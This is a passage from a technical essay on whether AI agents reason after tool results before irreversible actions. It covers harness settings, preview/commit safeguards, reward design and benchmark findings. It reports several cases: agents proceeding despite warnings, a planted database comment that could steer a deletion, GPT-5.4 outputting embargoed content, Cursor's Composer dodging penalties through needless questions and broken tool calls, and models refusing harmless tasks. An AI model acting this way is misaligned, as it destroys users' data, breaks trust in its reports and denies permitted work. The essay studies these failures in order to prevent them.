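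The stronger argument is that general rules need interpretation. If the last write came from an account called svc-mon-02, the model has to decide, after seeing the name, whether that suggests the database is in use. A narrower rule about recent writes is easier to apply, but it stops the agent whenever a monitoring job has written to the database. It also misses a database that the finance team only reads, once a quarter, and one that another system is configured to use as its emergency replacement. The engineer and the agent may not have thought of either case. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* makes the same point about coding: the more work the model does, the more unknowns it may run into, and planning ahead isn't always enough.

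Results from Liu and colleagues partly support this. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of their eight categories. On average, models handled both versions of a task correctly, acting in one and stopping in the other, only 28% of the time. But reasons to stop that were visible from the start were about as hard to act on as those that appeared in a tool result. Contradictory instructions, which a model can spot before doing anything, were the second-hardest category. Thinking after a result would help a model interpret it, but models also often interpret badly when they have all the information at the start.

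*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) suggests a sensible way to combine the two approaches. Its planner simulates many possible futures and gives each candidate plan an alternative to change to after an observation. It sorts the futures into two groups by how similar they would look to the agent at that point. For each group, it assumes the agent will either continue or change plans, whichever reaches the goal sooner on average, and it scores the plan on the results. In one example, a good plan checks a switch before walking to whichever door is open. The agent never executes the alternative directly; the planner includes it so that plans that gather information first score well.

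The database agent could divide its reasoning similarly, thinking at the start so that it inspects before deleting, and again after the inspection to work out what the write means. It wouldn't need to think at length at every step in between. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) has the model choose each time whether to reason before acting or act directly, and aims to train models to reason selectively without hurting task performance. But task performance may be the wrong thing to protect here, because if only one database in twenty is live, a model could skip the crucial reasoning and still complete 95% of its tasks correctly.

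### Whether late reasoning is better reasoning

An agent that reasons just before a dangerous step has more information, but it may also be less impartial. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that if an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, later steps build on it. Suppose the database agent assumes early on that the database is idle. By step 40 it has removed the database from the documentation and revoked several accounts' access. It then finds a recent write, which implies that much of this work was a mistake, and it may look for an innocent explanation. A rule it wrote before starting wouldn't have been influenced by the work it had already done.

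The agent has also read more text that other people wrote. Someone could have planted a comment in the database saying that all recent writes come from a monitoring job and that the owner has approved the deletion. A model that reasons about the write might cite the comment as evidence and decide to go ahead with the deletion.

Models can reason about a warning and then disregard it. Many of the older agents that Zhao and colleagues tested mentioned the second matching record in their reasoning and acted anyway. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Neither case shows that momentum or planted text caused the failure.

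A developer's prompt can also make an agent more likely to continue with its plan. To reduce overthinking on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests telling the model to commit to an approach and not revisit its decisions unless new information directly contradicts its reasoning. A recent write makes it less likely that the database is idle, but doesn't directly contradict that belief, so a model that followed this instruction literally might go ahead with its plan.

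The 40 steps of work and the planted comment can still influence the model if it skips the later thinking, because they remain in its input when it chooses its next action. The rule it wrote at the start may have little effect by then. The important question is whether fresh reasoning makes the model more or less vulnerable to these influences.

The paired tasks that Liu and colleagues designed offer a good way to test this. The two versions of each task differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. For the database task, researchers could pause a run just after the inspection result and continue it many times from there, with and without new thinking. They would repeat this with the inspection at step 3 and at step 40, and with and without the planted comment. If momentum corrupts late reasoning, *q*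 should be lower at step 40 than at step 3, and the drop should be larger when the model thinks. If planted text corrupts reasoning, adding the comment should reduce *q* more with thinking than without. A model that wrote a stopping rule at the start and did no later thinking would show how much the initial plan achieves by itself. The researchers would also need to count how often the agent stops needlessly when the database is idle.

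Estimating *q* would require running each condition many times. When Liu and colleagues repeated their benchmark three times, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent results on 16% of the tasks where it should have stopped, and Kimi K2.5 on 37%. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 runs per condition would distinguish a *q* of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Distinguishing 0.78 from 0.84, which fall on either side of the break-even point in the database example, would take about 670 runs per condition.

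## Steps that run without fresh thinking, and how to add it

The database agent has its best chance of avoiding a mistake just after it inspects the database, but it may write its next command without thinking about what it found. Claude and GPT models can think after a tool result, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees that they will. Sometimes the model skips the thinking, and sometimes the developer has chosen a feature or setting that prevents it, usually to save time or money.

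### When the model decides not to think

In adaptive mode, Claude can skip thinking after a tool result even at max effort, usually because the step looks simple. This saves tokens, but simple steps can be dangerous. For example, an agent might read "Last write: one hour ago" and then delete the database with a short command, without considering that the database may still be in use.

Anthropic used to describe Claude as always thinking at the two highest effort levels, xhigh and max. It has since dropped that wording, so developers who relied on it should check what their agents do. Anthropic suggests running a sample of real traffic and counting how often thinking blocks appear. A separate count for the steps just before dangerous actions would help, since an agent could think on most steps but not on those.

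Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come closest to thinking at every step. At high effort and above, they think before almost every reply, according to Anthropic's late-2026 guidance. If "almost every" meant 98%, a 50-step turn would still have an average of one step without thinking.

Anthropic says that in the older manual mode, which uses a fixed thinking budget, Claude thinks on every request. After a tool result, this can only be true where interleaved thinking works. On Sonnet 4.6, replacing a fixed budget and the beta header with adaptive thinking therefore lets the model skip thinking where it previously couldn't.

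Developers can also discourage thinking by accident. One of Anthropic's sample instructions for reducing thinking ends, "When in doubt, respond directly." That is reasonable advice for a chatbot, but an agent ought to think when it is unsure whether to delete something.

### Forced tool calls

Normally the model chooses whether to call a tool. A developer can instead force it to call at least one tool, or a particular tool, for example to make sure it looks up an account instead of guessing. On Claude models that accept forced calls, the response starts with the call and has no thinking block, so the model fills in the tool's inputs without reasoning first.

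As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic rejects forced tool calls on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. It also rejects them on any model in manual thinking mode. Other models, including Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, accept them in adaptive mode. A forced call skips thinking even on Fable 5, where developers can't turn thinking off.

Anthropic recommends leaving the choice of tool to the model and explaining in the prompt when to use it. This lets the model think first, but it might then not call the tool at all. Where a model accepts forced calls, a developer can force the agent to inspect the database, but forcing the deletion would be a mistake. Forcing only the inspection ensures that the agent looks at the database and lets it think about the result on the next request, when no call is forced.

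A developer could also get written reasoning by forcing the model to call a tool like Anthropic's "think" tool, whose only input is text, after the inspection. The model would then have to write something about the result before acting. This would suit Claude Haiku 4.5, which can't think between tool calls, as long as the developer leaves manual thinking off. It may not work on Opus 5 or Fable 5, which can refuse requests to write out their reasoning.

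### Several calls at once

Claude's latest models often request several independent tool calls in one response, so they can't think between those calls. Anthropic offers a prompt that raises the rate of these parallel requests to about 100%. The prompt makes an exception for calls that need a value from an earlier result, such as an ID.

That exception doesn't protect the database. The agent already knows the database's name from the engineer's request, and that is all it needs to write the deletion command. By the prompt's test, inspecting the database and deleting it are independent, so the model could request both together. A developer who uses this prompt should add that a deletion always depends on the inspection, even if the deletion command uses no value from the inspection's results.

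A developer can also turn off parallel calls. Brian announced on OpenAI's developer forum that setting parallel_tool_calls to false in the company's older Chat Completions and Assistants interfaces limits the model to one function per request. The model then receives each result before it can request another call, though it may still skip thinking. This is slower because three harmless lookups now take three requests.

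The harness can also reject calls selectively. If a response contains two lookups and a deletion, the harness can run the lookups and return an error for the deletion, asking the model to read the results and then request the deletion again as the only call. On GPT-6 models, the developer should also avoid marking the lookups as asynchronous, since the model could then go on to the deletion while they are still running.

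### Calls made from a script

Both companies let a model write a program that calls tools, so that it doesn't have to request each call separately. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within their budgets. If Claude called the tools directly, they would return thousands of expense items to it. Instead, Claude writes a Python script that looks up all 20 employees and returns only those who overspent. The intermediate results never enter the model's context, and the model generates nothing between the calls.

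The script can still react to what it finds, but only in ways the model wrote in advance. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to delete 20 databases that people describe as idle. The agent writes a loop that deletes each one if it was last written to more than 30 days ago, then prints "17 deleted, 3 skipped". The script returns only that line to the model. If the finance team reads one of the 17 once a quarter, the model cannot catch this before the database is gone. If 5% of such databases are live, as in the earlier example, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is.

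OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature that uses JavaScript. It recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model. It also recommends direct calls by default for actions that write data or may need approval, and for tools whose output the developer can't predict. In its example, a program compares a product's stock with demand but must not change anything. The model calls tools directly to get approval before any inventory change.

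The same division would work for the 20 databases. A script could collect each one's last write, recent readers and backup status, and return them in a table. The model would think about the table and then request each deletion directly.

Keeping dangerous tools out of scripts usually sacrifices little, because the largest gains from scripts come from searching and filtering. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 45.3% to 61.6%. In customer service tests where the agent made one or two calls at a time, Anthropic found that scripts left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. Bulk deletion is an exception, since a loop costs less than 20 separate requests.

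#### Keeping control of the calls

Developers use a field called allowed_callers to specify whether the model, a script or both may call a tool. Anthropic describes the field as guiding Claude, so a harness shouldn't rely on it to block calls. Each tool call also has a label showing whether it came from a script. The script pauses while the harness runs the tool, so the harness can check the label and refuse a deletion that came from a script. It has to do this by returning an error to the script, and the error may not reach the model until the script ends.

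A person can approve scripted calls too, but Claude's script stops waiting for a result after about four minutes, and Claude typically retries the call. If the call makes a payment, and the person approves the original request after the script has stopped waiting and then approves the retry, the agent may pay twice. OpenAI advises designing tools so that a retry can't repeat an unsafe action, and requiring approval for high-impact actions whether they come from the model or a program.

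None of these controls covers an ordinary command line. With the backup files, an agent could run

find /backups -name "*.sql" -mtime +90 -delete

which finds every matching file more than 90 days old and deletes it immediately. The harness sees one tool call. The model never sees the list of files, so it can't think about whether one of them is the last good copy of the customer database. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict what the agent's account can delete or have the harness screen commands before it runs them.

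### Changing the thinking mode partway through a turn

A developer might leave thinking off for the routine part of a job and turn it on just before a deletion. With Claude this can fail, because the whole turn has to run in one thinking mode. If the harness turns thinking on between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's servers silently disable it for that request. The agent then handles the deletion without thinking, while the developer believes thinking is on.

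Developers can make this mistake on models that let them turn thinking off, such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, where thinking can't be turned off.

The safest remedy is to leave thinking on for the whole turn and vary the effort instead. If routine steps must run without thinking, the developer can tell the agent to stop and report before it deletes anything. That report ends the turn, so the harness can enable thinking when it sends the next user message.

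### Settings that turn thinking off

Some agents don't think between calls because of how the developer configured them, and this isn't always obvious. The table combines Anthropic's rules as of 25 November 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, from late 2026.

| Model | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking setting in the request | No thinking |
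| Claude Sonnet 5 | "disabled" | No thinking |
| Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | "disabled", at high effort or below | No thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools", at high effort or below | No up-front thinking |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Manual mode | Thinking only before the first tool call |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Manual mode, the only one available | Thinking only before the first tool call |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Effort "none" | No separate reasoning |

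On the four models in the first row, the developer has to turn adaptive mode on, so an agent moved from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 with no other change would stop thinking.

The name "between_tools" also misleadingly suggests that Sonnet 5.5 will skip its initial planning and think after each result instead. Anthropic promises only progress updates between calls, which are not interleaved thinking. A developer who needs the model to reason about tool results should use adaptive thinking.

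OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, can also rule out reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through it only at effort "none". The Chat Completions examples in OpenAI's guide to function calling use GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning disabled, so an agent built from them won't reason between calls. Developers can add reasoning by moving to the Responses API and choosing a higher effort level.

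### Directing thinking to a dangerous step

Even when all the settings are correct, the model may not think before an important step. Developers can make thinking more likely by naming the actions that call for it. Anthropic's sample prompt for Opus 4.6 has the model ask the user for confirmation before certain actions, and gives examples of three kinds: destructive operations, operations that are hard to reverse, and operations that other people will see, such as posting a comment or sending a message. It also includes an instruction not to use destructive actions as a shortcut around obstacles. A developer could use the same list to tell the model when to think.

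Anthropic also has a general prompt that asks Claude to reflect carefully on tool results and use its thinking to plan the next step. This covers unexpected results that a list of actions would miss, but it applies equally to trivial ones. For the database agent, a more specific instruction might be "Before deleting a database, think about who or what might still be using it." It specifies the action and the question but leaves the reasoning steps to the agent. Anthropic says general instructions often work better than a detailed plan written by hand.

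To prevent needless searching, OpenAI suggests having GPT-5.5 check after each result whether it can now answer the user's request with useful evidence. An agent that deletes things needs almost the opposite check, which is whether anything in the result suggests it should stop. OpenAI also advises reserving words such as "never" for real invariants, including safety rules, so the word is appropriate in an instruction like "Never delete a database without inspecting it."

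The timing of an instruction may also matter. A sentence in the system prompt could be 80,000 tokens back by the time the agent is ready to delete something. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends using a temporary system message after each round of results to repeat an instruction about batching tool calls. Anthropic says these reminders don't pile up in the history or invalidate later thinking blocks. A harness could use the same method to send a warning about deletions only when an inspection result arrives.

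Prompts like these encourage fresh thinking but don't guarantee it. Anthropic warns that their effect can depend on exact wording and tells developers to test them. Copying a sample prompt whole can also have the opposite of the intended effect. One in OpenAI's guide asks GPT-6 Astra to do all the preparation first, so that the user approves a concrete result, but it ends by telling the model not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". Given that instruction, the model might dismiss the risk that a supposedly idle database is live, without checking.

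Raising the effort before a risky phase is simpler because the developer doesn't have to find the right words. On models that support it, the harness can do this partway through a conversation without losing the cache. With GPT-6 models, the new level stays until the harness changes it, so the harness should lower it after the risky phase. But Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", so raising it doesn't guarantee that the model will think at a particular step.

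The harness also has to raise the effort before the model generates a dangerous command. When a deletion command arrives, it is too late. The harness has to raise the effort one request earlier, when it sends back the inspection result, so it has to recognize which results come before dangerous actions.

### Preview first, then commit

One way to create that moment is to split the dangerous tool in two. The first tool, preview, reports what a proposed action would do, without doing it, and returns a random ID. The second, commit, accepts only that ID and carries out the action. For the database agent, preview might report the last write and the account that made it, the applications that have connected recently, any system that would switch to this database in an emergency, and whether last night's backup can be restored.

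The ID stops the model from requesting both calls in one response, because it can't know the ID until it has received the preview. The harness can also check that nothing relevant has changed since. If the agent previewed action *x* at step *s* and tries to commit it at step *t*, the harness allows it only if

*s* < *t* and state*ₛ*(*x*) = state*ₜ*(*x*)

where the state is whatever the preview reported, such as the time of the last write. If an application writes to the database between the two steps, the harness refuses and the agent has to request a new preview.

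| The harness refuses a commit if | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|
| It has no valid preview ID | Deleting without looking |
| The database has changed since the preview | Relying on old information |
| The agent has already used the ID | Repeating an action after a timeout |
| The call came from a script | Passing the ID along without the model seeing the preview |
| The response contains no thinking block | Committing with no fresh thinking |

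The script rule is essential because a script can read the ID and pass it straight to the commit tool. The harness would then record a preview followed by a commit, even though neither result had reached the model.

The rule requiring a thinking block is optional and less reliable, since a block may contain only a progress update. If the block is missing, the harness can return an error with instructions to review the preview and try again. The rule would be a nuisance with a model that often skips thinking on easy deletions.

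Unlike a prompt or an effort setting, these refusals are hard limits that the model can't override, as long as the commit tool is the only way to delete a database. If the agent also has a command line and an administrator's password, it can delete the database directly.

The limits ensure that the model receives the preview before it commits, but not that it reasons well about the contents. Results from Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often models go ahead despite a warning. In their tests, 62.6% of runs stopped, 27.6% went ahead after seeing the warning, and the rest never saw it. If a preview had shown the warning in every run, and the models that missed it had heeded it as often as the others did, the share that stopped would have risen to 62.6 / (62.6 + 27.6), or about 69%. This is still below the 81% that the database agent needs to break even.

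The preview can also put the important facts together in one short result, which should make them harder to miss than if they were scattered over forty steps. It also signals to the harness that a commit may come next, so this is the best time to raise the effort or send a reminder. But the preview helps only if it reports the right things. If the developer didn't think to include applications that only read the database, the preview won't show the finance team's quarterly report, and more thinking about the preview won't reveal it.

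A preview also gives a person something specific to approve. OpenAI reports that additional confirmation and automated review improved the results of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in its test of unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely.

If an agent should never pay anyone, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can only request payments, which a person then sends. Anthropic also supplies a prompt instructing Claude not to send payments itself, but says that the prompt "doesn't enforce anything" and that a person should still approve every call that could move money. The prompt can conflict with the approval step, because if the agent's only payment tool waits for approval, Claude won't call it when following the prompt, and the person never sees a request to approve.

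## Whether training teaches care after a tool result

A harness can show a model a preview and make the model likely to think before it commits. Training largely determines what the model writes at that point. One model might work out the syntax of the delete command, while another might consider who still reads the database.

### Learning to think between actions

Giving a reasoning model a tool doesn't make it reason between tool calls. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking models a Python interpreter for hard competition mathematics. The larger model almost never used it, yet its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%. The smaller one averaged 0.07 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%.

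In one attempt, the larger model worked through a counting problem in text and got 75.625, even though the answer had to be a whole number. It then wrote a single program based on the same mistaken assumptions. The program's integer division dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. A version trained to use the interpreter throughout its reasoning found the correct answer, 88.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned that version on another model's worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Early in the fine-tuning, the model called the interpreter much more often but solved fewer problems. It had learned to call the interpreter before learning to use it well, and reinforcement learning that began from this point collapsed. A model could presumably also learn to write a paragraph after every tool result before it learns to use the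 result.

DeepSeek started with examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, but few that combined them. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company wrote a system prompt telling the model to make tool calls inside its reasoning. The model did this unreliably, but it succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior.

Some of the filters MiniMax used to choose M2's interleaved training examples reward a kind of care. For open-ended research reports, a judge model scored how well each report handled uncertainty and disclosed risks. For office work, the scoring covered critical errors and undesirable behavior. For bug fixes, the tests checked that the bug was gone and that everything else still worked. These filters apply to what the agent reports or delivers, so an agent could pass them after taking a dangerous step that happened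 to turn out well.

### What the rewards count

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which habits a model keeps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists three rewards for reasoning and agent tasks: a rule-based check of the outcome, a penalty for length, and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks, mostly searches or software problems. It designed the more general tasks to be hard to solve but easy to verify. In one, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant and within a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A program can check the finished itinerary, and a bad draft causes no harm.

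Rewards like these can still produce checking. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 often verifies its own work redundantly, so much that it overruns its context window. Checking presumably helped it get answers right in training. But this is a habit of checking answers, and DeepSeek treats the excess as a problem to fix.

MiniMax uses a more elaborate reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the reward at step *t* as

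*r*ₜ = *α* · *r*ₜ(process) + *β* · *r*ₜ(speed) + *r*ₜ(performance)

where *α* and *β* set the weight of the first two terms relative to the third. The speed term is *h*(*T*/*T*₀), where *T* is how long the run took, *T*₀ is a reference time, and *h* falls as the ratio rises. The table shows how each term would probably treat an agent that inspects a database before deleting it.

| Term | What it measures | Effect of the inspection |
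|---|---|---|
| Process | Mixed languages, malformed tool calls, well-structured reasoning steps | A gain if the reasoning is well structured, perhaps whatever it concludes |
| Speed | Time taken, compared with the reference | A loss, because inspecting takes time |
| Performance | Success at the task | A gain only if the success check would catch a wrong deletion |

MiniMax credits each step with the rewards that come from that step onwards, minus a baseline. An inspection at step 3 can therefore earn credit for a good result at step 40, but so can every step in between.

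The speed term is the most worrying for safety. MiniMax added it so that the model would learn to run tools in parallel, but running calls in parallel also removes the chance to think between them. If the success check doesn't test for damage, a run where the model requests the inspection and the deletion in one response will score higher than a run where it reads the inspection result first.

#### The size of a mistake

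Even a check that catches every wrong deletion may not teach enough caution. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and *p* is again the probability that the database is live. The expected reward is then 1 − *p* for deleting and *p* for stopping. A model that maximized this reward would delete whenever *p* was below 50%, but with the payoffs used earlier, it should delete only when *p* is below about 1%.

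After the agent sees a recent write, *p* is 34%. If it can't find out more, this reward favors deleting. If it can look up which account made the write, that check raises the expected reward from 0.66 to nearly 1, so training should encourage it. But before the agent has seen anything, deleting is right 95% of the time. Any amount of inspection would then add at most 0.05 to the expected reward, and a modest speed bonus could outweigh that.

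A developer could fix this with a larger penalty. If deleting an idle database earns 1, deleting a live one costs *c*, and stopping earns 0, the agent should delete only when

*p* < 1/(1 + *c*)

A threshold of 1% requires *c* to be about 100. But some versions of the training algorithm cancel the size of the penalty. He and colleagues, like DeepSeek, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. DeepSeek subtracts the average from each score. He and colleagues also divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

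Suppose a model attempts the task four times with a live database, and it stops three times and deletes once. The deletion then gets the following training signal:

| Penalty for deleting | Average subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 100 | −75 | −1.73 |

In the last column, a catastrophe counts the same as a minor error. If the model can't tell live databases from idle ones, this method pushes it towards deleting whenever idle ones are more common, however large the penalty for deleting a live one. DeepSeek's version preserves the difference between catastrophes and minor errors, but none of the three rewards it lists for agent tasks specifically penalizes irreversible mistakes.

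There is also evidence that rewarding outcomes can fail to teach agents to gather information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training on two sets of tasks, one of them medical, that required it to seek information before answering. Its reward rose, but its actions became no more informative and sometimes less so. The paper's explanation is that when a model is bad at using what it learns, an informative action earns little extra reward, so training does little to reinforce it. A database agent that ignores recent writes would likewise gain nothing from inspecting, and training could teach it to stop.

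### Practicing recovery in DeepTool

He and colleagues' *DeepTool* project also trains models to respond to bad results. The training examples, which are mathematics problems, come from two cooperating models. At each step:

1. A manager model, which can see a reference solution, writes a short guide to what should happen next without revealing any numerical results.
2. An actor model, which sees the problem, the history and the guide but not the solution, writes a thought and some code.
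3. With a fixed probability, the software sabotages the step. Half the time it corrupts the code, for example by introducing a typo. Otherwise it leaves the code alone and returns a fake failure, such as a timeout.
4. The manager sees the error and guides the actor to fix it at the next step.

The probability of sabotage was 0.1 in the fine-tuning examples and 0.2 in the reinforcement learning ones. In one published example, the code contains "imprt" instead of "import" and fails to run. The model identifies the typo in its next thought, corrects it and gets the right answer.

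For reinforcement learning, He and colleagues split each example into separate steps. The model receives the correct history up to that point and writes a thought *th* and an action *a*, which they compare with a reference action *a*\*:

*r* = format(*th*, *a*) × similarity(*a*, *a*\*)

The format term is 1 if the output has the right structure and 0 otherwise. Similarity is twice the length of the matching stretches of text, divided by the combined length of the two actions. The thought's content doesn't affect the score, so training rewards any reasoning that leads to the right action.

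Training still shapes the thoughts, because when an action scores well, training reinforces the whole output, including the thoughts that led to the action. This matters because a model's actions can depend heavily on what it has just written. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with agents that had to move log files but leave locked ones alone. It paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning written for the other version. The model's action followed the reasoning even when the history contradicted it. Better reasoning after a tool result should therefore lead to better actions, but a model that wrongly writes "this file is unlocked" may move a locked file.

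#### Results with and without thinking

He and colleagues compared models that they had fine-tuned to think at each step with models that they had fine-tuned to use tools without thinking. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking | With thinking, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
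| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

With thinking, the score on AIME 2024 more than doubled. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by a similar amount, from 17.1% to 36.2%. Reinforcement learning usually raised scores further, but it lowered the larger model's score on AMC 2023 and the smaller model's score on AIME 2025.

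The comparison doesn't show that the thinking has to come between tool calls. He and colleagues didn't test a model that did all its thinking before the first call, so some or all of the gain could come from thinking, regardless of when it happens. They also fine-tuned the thinking model on examples of up to 15,000 tokens, but limited the other model's examples to 7,000.

Accuracy also rose with the number of thinking tokens allowed per step until it leveled off, which took more tokens on harder problems. With a very small allowance, the model sometimes did worse than the one that didn't think at all, because its reasoning was shallow or cut off. A developer who sets a low limit to save money could therefore get worse results than by turning thinking off.

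It is also unclear how much the sabotage contributed. He and colleagues compared their examples with ones produced by ordinary prompting, and theirs reached the correct answer more often, by 1 to 9 percentage points depending on the type of problem. But ordinary prompting used neither the manager nor the sabotage, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also measured the quality of the examples, not the models trained on them.

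### Errors that can't be retried

An agent can afford a mistake that it can correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and failures are visible and harmless, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With *s* = 0.8 and three attempts, the chance of success is 99.2%. Trying something and fixing it if it breaks therefore works very well, and much of the training described above rewards it. A model deleting the only copy of a database gets one attempt, so its chance of success stays at 80%.

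Three details of *DeepTool* would cause problems if a developer reused it unchanged for an agent with dangerous tools. They were harmless in the original project, where the model only ran calculations.

Every injected failure returns an error message. Deleting the wrong database normally returns a success message, so a model that has learned to reconsider after errors gets no cue to do so, and by then it is too late to prevent the deletion. Retrying after a timeout is right for a calculation but can repeat a payment.

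The format term also discourages stopping early. At every step before the last one in the reference example, the model scores zero unless it makes a tool call, so stopping to say that something looks wrong earns no more than outputting nonsense.

Finally, commands with similar text can do very different things. Suppose the reference action is "ls /backups", which lists some backups. The formula gives 0.72 to "rm -r /backups", which deletes them all, but only 0.56 to "find /backups -type f", which also lists the files.

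An agent trained to predict what its actions will do is better placed to avoid a bad deletion, but it can accurately predict that data will be gone without treating that as a reason to stop. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model for accurately predicting the next state of its environment, then trains it for task success. This beat training for task success alone by 6.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench. Those scores measure completed tasks, not how careful the agent was.

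### Training aimed at care itself

A few projects from 2026 do train agents to consider harm, permission or reversibility before they act. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its method is called MOSAIC, a name that He and colleagues also use for their way of generating examples.

At each step the agent writes a plan, may add a separate safety check, and then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses to continue. The check covers harmful intent, sensitive data, changes to permissions and irreversible effects, including risks revealed by a recent tool result. The agent decides when to write a check, and training adjusts that decision along with the rest of its behavior.

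The agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and a turn over 400 tokens loses points in proportion to the excess.

The judge is given every step, so it can reward care that an outcome check would miss. Suppose the database is idle and all four attempts delete it, but only one inspects it first. An outcome check would score them equally. If the judge ranks the careful attempt above the others and ties the rest, the careful one earns 3 points and the others earn 1 each. The length penalty can reduce this lead, since an 800-token turn loses one point, the same amount an attempt earns for beating one other.

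Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models on about 2,000 tasks and tested them on different benchmarks. The effects depended on how each model had behaved before:

| Model | Main change after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score on malicious tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Completion of harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85% |
| Phi-4 | Needless refusals fell by 56%, at some cost in safety |

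The instructions and the refusal tool can have a large effect without any training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of malicious tasks that the models refused rose from zero to over 90%. But the share of harmless tasks they refused also rose from zero, to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the database agent would stop. The benchmarks mostly test malicious requests, planted instructions and leaks of private data, but the engineer's request is well-meant, and the danger appears only when the agent inspects the database. Refusing also ends the task, when the best response to a recent write is usually to find out who made it or ask the engineer.

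OpenAI has trained for a situation closer to this one. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a second model play the user during reinforcement learning and make conflicting edits, and it rewarded the coding model for not reverting them. Because these edits happen after the agent starts, it has to respond to something it discovers partway through. However, the reward only covers leaving a user's edits alone, and the model might not apply the same restraint to a database.

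OpenAI describes broader training for a later model, but in less detail. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask the user for approval. It also penalized unauthorized actions wherever they came up in training. In adversarial workplace tests without the approval policy in its instructions, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed Astra's pre-training data and much else, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training for care. The tests also don't separate steps with fresh thinking from steps without it.

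Penalizing bad actions can backfire. *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a blog post, describes how Cursor, a code editor company, trained its Composer model with a penalty for unwanted edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, and its rate of editing dropped sharply. Earlier, it had learned to produce broken tool calls on hard tasks, because Cursor was filtering those out of the training data, which left them without a penalty.

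Composer's questions would have looked like caution to anyone who counted only bad edits. To avoid teaching an agent to ask about everything, a developer could train it on pairs of tasks like those Liu et al. built for testing, where one detail decides whether acting is right. Each run could start from a fixed history, as in He et al., just after the inspection result. That result would show a recent write by an application in one version and by a monitoring job in the other. The developer would reward the agent for stopping in the first version and for deleting in the second, and would penalize a wrong deletion far more than a needless question.

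## Whether agents that think between calls act more carefully

The obvious test would be to run one model on the same risky tasks with and without thinking between tool calls, and count the harmful actions. Anthropic ran a similar experiment in March 2025, before its models could think between calls. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool that only records text, so any benefit has to come from the model stopping to write.

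### The "think" tool

Anthropic tested thinking between tool calls on tau-bench, a simulated customer service test. The agent has to follow the written policy of an airline or a shop while it reads and changes database records. The airline's policy is harder to apply.

The benchmark's main score, pass^*k*, is the chance that the agent gets a task right in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If there are *m* tasks and the agent succeeds at them with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

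pass^*k* = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*ₘᵏ) / *m*

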